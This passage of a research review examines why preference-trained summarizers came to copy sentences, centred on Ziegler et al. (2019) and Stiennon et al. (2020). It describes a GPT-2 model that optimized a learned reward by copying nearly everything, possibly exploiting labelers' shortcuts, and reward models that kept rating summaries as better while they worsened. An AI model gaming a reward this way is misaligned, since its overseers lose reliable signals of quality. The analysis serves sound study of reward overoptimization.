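They justify the different treatment by arguing that CNN/Daily Mail and MediaSum do not have the same kind of noise as XSum. But CNN/Daily Mail also contains unsupported content. Flores and Cohan removed every training example whose reference contained a name, date or number not found in the article, which eliminated about 35% of CNN/Daily Mail and 46% of XSum. Some of these mismatches may only be different spellings of the same name, but the abstractive version of truncation would probably still train on the rest.

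Factual errors also appear to increase as copying falls. Goyal and colleagues ran an automatic checker for factual errors on summaries from each stage of ordinary fine-tuning. On CNN/Daily Mail, BART's copying dropped suddenly after about 30% of training, and the share of sentences with errors rose at the same point. With PEGASUS, both changes were gradual. The checker may exaggerate the connection if it favours copied text, as the checkers that Ladhak and colleagues tested did. On XSum, errors kept increasing after copying levelled off, probably because the model was learning the unsupported details in the references.

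All these error rates are for models trained in the ordinary way. Goyal and colleagues did not report any for the models they made more abstractive, so it is unknown how many errors the extra new wording introduced. They note that users can adjust the balance by changing the percentage of words ignored, but they tested only 20% for this purpose.

One of the two published summaries from the more abstractive CNN/Daily Mail model makes a serious error by reporting an approach to Latvian airspace as a violation of it. The article says that NATO jets took off to intercept Russian military aircraft "as they neared Latvian airspace". Ordinary BART copied this almost word for word, but the more abstractive model wrote that the Russian planes "flew into Latvian airspace, according to NATO".

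## Summaries trained on human preferences that became copies

Hand-written rewards, such as the one in DRESS or the reward for new phrases, can favour outputs that nobody would choose. Learning the reward from people's choices can also lead to copying, although it should avoid this problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summarizer to write what hired labelers liked best, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries were exact copies from the article. The model had no copy mechanism, and the labelers had no instructions to favour copying. A year later, much the same group changed its methods and got a model that copied about as much as one trained on human-written summaries.

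### Learning a reward from choices

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarize texts from two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and TL;DR. The TL;DR dataset contains posts from the discussion site Reddit, with summaries written by the posters themselves. The model read each text followed by "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") and continued with a summary of up to 75 tokens. Labelers saw four summaries of each text and picked the best.

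A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each summary y of a text x a score r(x, y), and the scores imply a probability for each choice:

P(labeler picks yᵢ) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ))

Training raises the predicted probability of the summary the labeler picked. For example, if a copy scores 1 and the other three summaries score 0, the predicted chance that the labeler picks the copy is 48%.

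Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summarizer to raise

R = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where π is the probability that the current model gives to the summary and ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The constant β was 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts, so the penalty was weaker for Reddit.

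The main version used 60,000 labels and no reference summaries. While the summarizer was training, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels and retrained the reward model 19 times, so that it could learn from the summarizer's latest outputs.

### How a mild preference becomes heavy copying

Labelers don't need a strong preference for copies to produce a model that copies nearly everything. The model that maximizes the reward above has probabilities proportional to

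ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Dividing by a small β magnifies differences in reward. Suppose 5% of the original model's summaries are copies, and a copy scores 0.5 higher than any other summary. This is a modest advantage, because Ziegler and colleagues scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 across the original model's summaries.

| β | Factor by which the odds of a copy rise | Share of copies in the best-scoring model |
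|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 89% |
| 0.03 | 17 million | Nearly 100% |

Real training falls short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap after two million samples in a simpler task with a known reward. The summarizer also copied less on Reddit than on news, even though the penalty was weaker on Reddit, so copies may have had a smaller advantage there.

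### What the model copied

The table compares four versions of GPT-2. The accuracy columns give the number of summaries, out of 30, in which Ziegler and colleagues found every statement supported by the source.

| Training | Whole sentences copied, TL;DR | Whole sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | – | – | 6 | 6 |
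| Reference summaries | – | – | 8 | 19 |
| Labelers' choices | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |
| Reference summaries, then labelers' choices | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |

The model trained only on labelers' choices, called the copier below, was by far the most accurate. The models trained on reference summaries used more of their own wording, but they often swapped names or combined parts of different sentences into false statements, as the pointer-generator had done.

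The models copied somewhat selectively. Their summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28.3% of Reddit posts and 77.6% of news articles, but for only 0.2% of posts that open with a word such as "hi" or "okay" and 1.4% of articles that open with a label such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues therefore call their models "smart copiers". But the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so training on the reward may have led the models to copy without teaching them what to skip.

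It is less clear why the model that started from reference summaries copied so much less. The formula suggests that its starting point contained fewer whole-sentence copies for the reward to magnify. This is plausible because human summaries rarely repeat whole sentences. However, the original GPT-2 didn't copy much either. It used the source's first three words about as often as the model trained on references, and its wording was the most novel of all. On news, copying may also have offered less of an advantage because the model trained on references was already accurate in 19 of 30 cases. That wouldn't explain the result on Reddit, where it was accurate in only eight. Training runs also varied considerably, and repeating them with human labelers was expensive.

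### What the labelers preferred

For each comparison in the next table, three labelers judged a pair of summaries for each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Copier preferred to model trained on references | 97% | 80% |
| Copier preferred to model trained on references, then choices | 80% | 74% |
| Copier preferred to human references | 96% | 84% |
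| Copier preferred to the source's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences preferred to human references | 97% | 89% |

ROUGE ranks the models differently. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average of the three ROUGE scores was 28.7 for the model that copied, 31.1 for the model trained on references and 31.6 for the model trained on both. ROUGE is a poor guide to quality, but the labelers' verdict isn't independent evidence either, because the same company's workforce had also supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a test shows the model satisfied its labelers, but not that the labelers judged what the researchers cared about.

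### Accuracy or a shortcut?

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The labeling instructions defined a summary as bad if it included information that doesn't appear in the text, but they didn't discourage copying. When the original GPT-2 copied, the result was accurate, so labelers picked it and training reinforced copying.

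The other explanation is that some labelers used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. Checking a paraphrase for accuracy means reading the source and comparing meanings, whereas a copied sentence is easy to recognize. A labeler who mainly looked for copied sentences could therefore work much faster.

Accuracy alone can explain why the model learned to copy and why labelers preferred it to the other models, whose summaries contained many false statements. It less easily explains why labelers preferred the copying model's summary to the human reference for 96% of posts, since people who summarize their own Reddit posts should usually get them right. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the labelers' judgments did not match the notion of quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn.

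The preference for the source's first three sentences over the copier's summaries fits both explanations. These sentences are always accurate, and they are the easiest copy to recognize because they open the text.

Agreement rates also give the shortcut explanation some support. When choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries, researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time and labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time, but researchers and labelers agreed only 38% of the time. The labelers may have shared a criterion that the researchers did not. This evidence is weak because the margins of error are up to five points and the paper's main text puts agreement between researchers and labelers at 46%, not 38%.

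The quality checks would have been poor at catching a shortcut. The labeling company mixed in test questions with known answers, but it had made them from the original GPT-2's summaries. As the summarizer changed, its outputs began to look different from the test questions, so a labeler could in principle have spotted the tests and taken care only with those. Because collection was continuous, some of a careless worker's labels might also have trained the reward model before the company identified that worker.

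For news, the reference summaries may partly explain the copying. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used more closely supervised labelers, who also preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference, with average ratings of 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. Part of the gap came from length, since the opening sentences were 50% longer. Adjusting for length reduced their rating to 5.68.

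The researchers then checked 143 of these comparisons and looked closely at the 20 in which the labeler strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed the reader had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information not in the article. A careful labeler would have good reason to reject such references, so the 84% for news is weak evidence of a shortcut.

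The Reddit result is harder to explain this way. Stiennon and colleagues found that simple extracts did poorly on TL;DR in their human evaluations, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred a post's first three sentences to its human summary 97% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, and they kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a reversal this complete suggests that the 2019 labelers were judging by something other than overall quality.

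### Changing how labelers work

Stiennon and colleagues made several changes at once. They collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which gave them time to check the labels. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, showed them cases of disagreement and dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, so labelers had less reason to hurry.

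Labelers now compared two summaries instead of four, and they had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post. This was meant to expose ambiguous wording, but it probably also discouraged the shortcut, because a labeler can't look for copied sentences before seeing the source. The published part of the instructions has no rule against copying. Under it, labelers consider first whether a summary captures the essence of the post, then whether it is clear and accurate.

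With these procedures, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. (These figures aren't comparable with those of 2019, because random choices agree 50% of the time with two summaries and 25% with four.)

Stiennon and colleagues also changed the starting model. They used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and first trained them on the TL;DR reference summaries. The drift penalty then kept each summarizer close to the model trained on those summaries rather than to the original language model.

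They measured copying by bigram overlap, a version of the copy rate that counts word pairs only if they appear in the same order as in the source. None of the models in the table were trained on news summaries.

| Training | TL;DR, 1.3B | TL;DR, 6.7B | CNN/Daily Mail, 1.3B | CNN/Daily Mail, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with example summaries in the prompt | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
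| TL;DR references | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| TL;DR references, then labelers' choices | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

Training on labelers' choices raised copying by four to five points in the smaller model and lowered it by three to six points in the larger one. This overlap measure differs from the 2019 rates of whole-sentence copying, but a model that copied 71% of its sentences would normally have an overlap of about 70% or more, so neither model copied that much.

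Labelers also liked the less extractive summaries. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human references for 61% of posts, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on references. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 65% after adjusting for length. Labelers also rated the models trained on their choices as more accurate than those trained only on references. Therefore, a preference for a model's summaries over human ones does not alone show that labelers are rewarding copies.

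### Whether labelers still favoured copies

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often labelers, given two summaries, chose the one with the higher bigram overlap. If copying were unrelated to their choices, the rate would be 50%.

| Both summaries written by | Labelers chose the more copied one | Two labelers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model trained on references | 58.0% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B model trained on references | 56.4% | 70.8% |
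| 6.7B model trained on references, then choices | 52.7% | 60.4% |

The labelers still slightly preferred copying, but they were probably not using it as a shortcut. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers themselves chose the more copied summary 62.3% of the time (standard error 4.1 points). A small model makes mistakes when it paraphrases, so a careful reader will often prefer the summary that paraphrases less. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model after preference training, the labelers' preference was barely distinguishable from chance.

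The reward models learned to reward more than copying. The larger model scored the human reference above the first three sentences of the Reddit post 56.4% of the time, and the smaller one did so 63.0% of the time.

Optimizing a learned reward too strongly can still make summaries worse. In a separate experiment, Stiennon and colleagues gradually weakened the drift penalty. The summaries improved at first, but then labelers liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted that they were getting better. The penalty therefore limits the damage from any error in the reward, including too strong a preference for copies.

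The experiments did not separate the changes, so it is impossible to tell which did most to reduce copying. Training on reference summaries first probably mattered a lot, since it had already cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on TL;DR in 2019. But the 2019 labelers preferred the copying model to that less extractive one by 80% to 20%. With their choices as the reward, longer training or a weaker penalty might well have brought the copying back. Better labels reduced the pressure to copy, and the starting model affected how quickly the summarizer responded to it.

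### Preference training since 2025

Recent accuracy results suggest that preference training does not usually turn current models into copiers. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, compared models before and after training on human preferences for TL;DR summaries. Scores on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports a summary, fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 for LLaMA-3.2. This evidence about copying is indirect, but a model that had started copying whole sentences would probably have scored higher, as the 2019 copier did when people checked its accuracy.

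Ye and colleagues attribute such losses to labelers who judge overall quality and overlook factual errors. Instead of human choices, they used pairs of similar summaries where two automatic checkers agreed on which was more accurate. After direct preference optimization on these pairs, BART's AlignScore on TL;DR rose to 94.2.

One of the two checkers measures similarity to the source, so some of the gain may come from extra copying, as it did for the methods Ladhak and colleagues tested. However, Ye and colleagues describe their summaries as more abstract, with fewer details.

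Preference training can also increase the use of source words when the preferred examples contain more copying. Long and colleagues trained a question-answering model with preferred answers that copied heavily from a given passage. They ran each question with and without the passage and examined the model's candidate tokens at each step. They attributed likely tokens that occurred in the passage to the passage, and tokens that were likely without it to the model's own knowledge.

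After training, the model gave more weight to tokens from the passage, and did so earlier in the answer, while giving less weight to its own knowledge. Its internal vectors for passage tokens hardly changed, but those for tokens from its own knowledge changed substantially. Long and colleagues infer that the training mainly reduced the model's confidence in its own knowledge, so that passage tokens outweighed it more easily.
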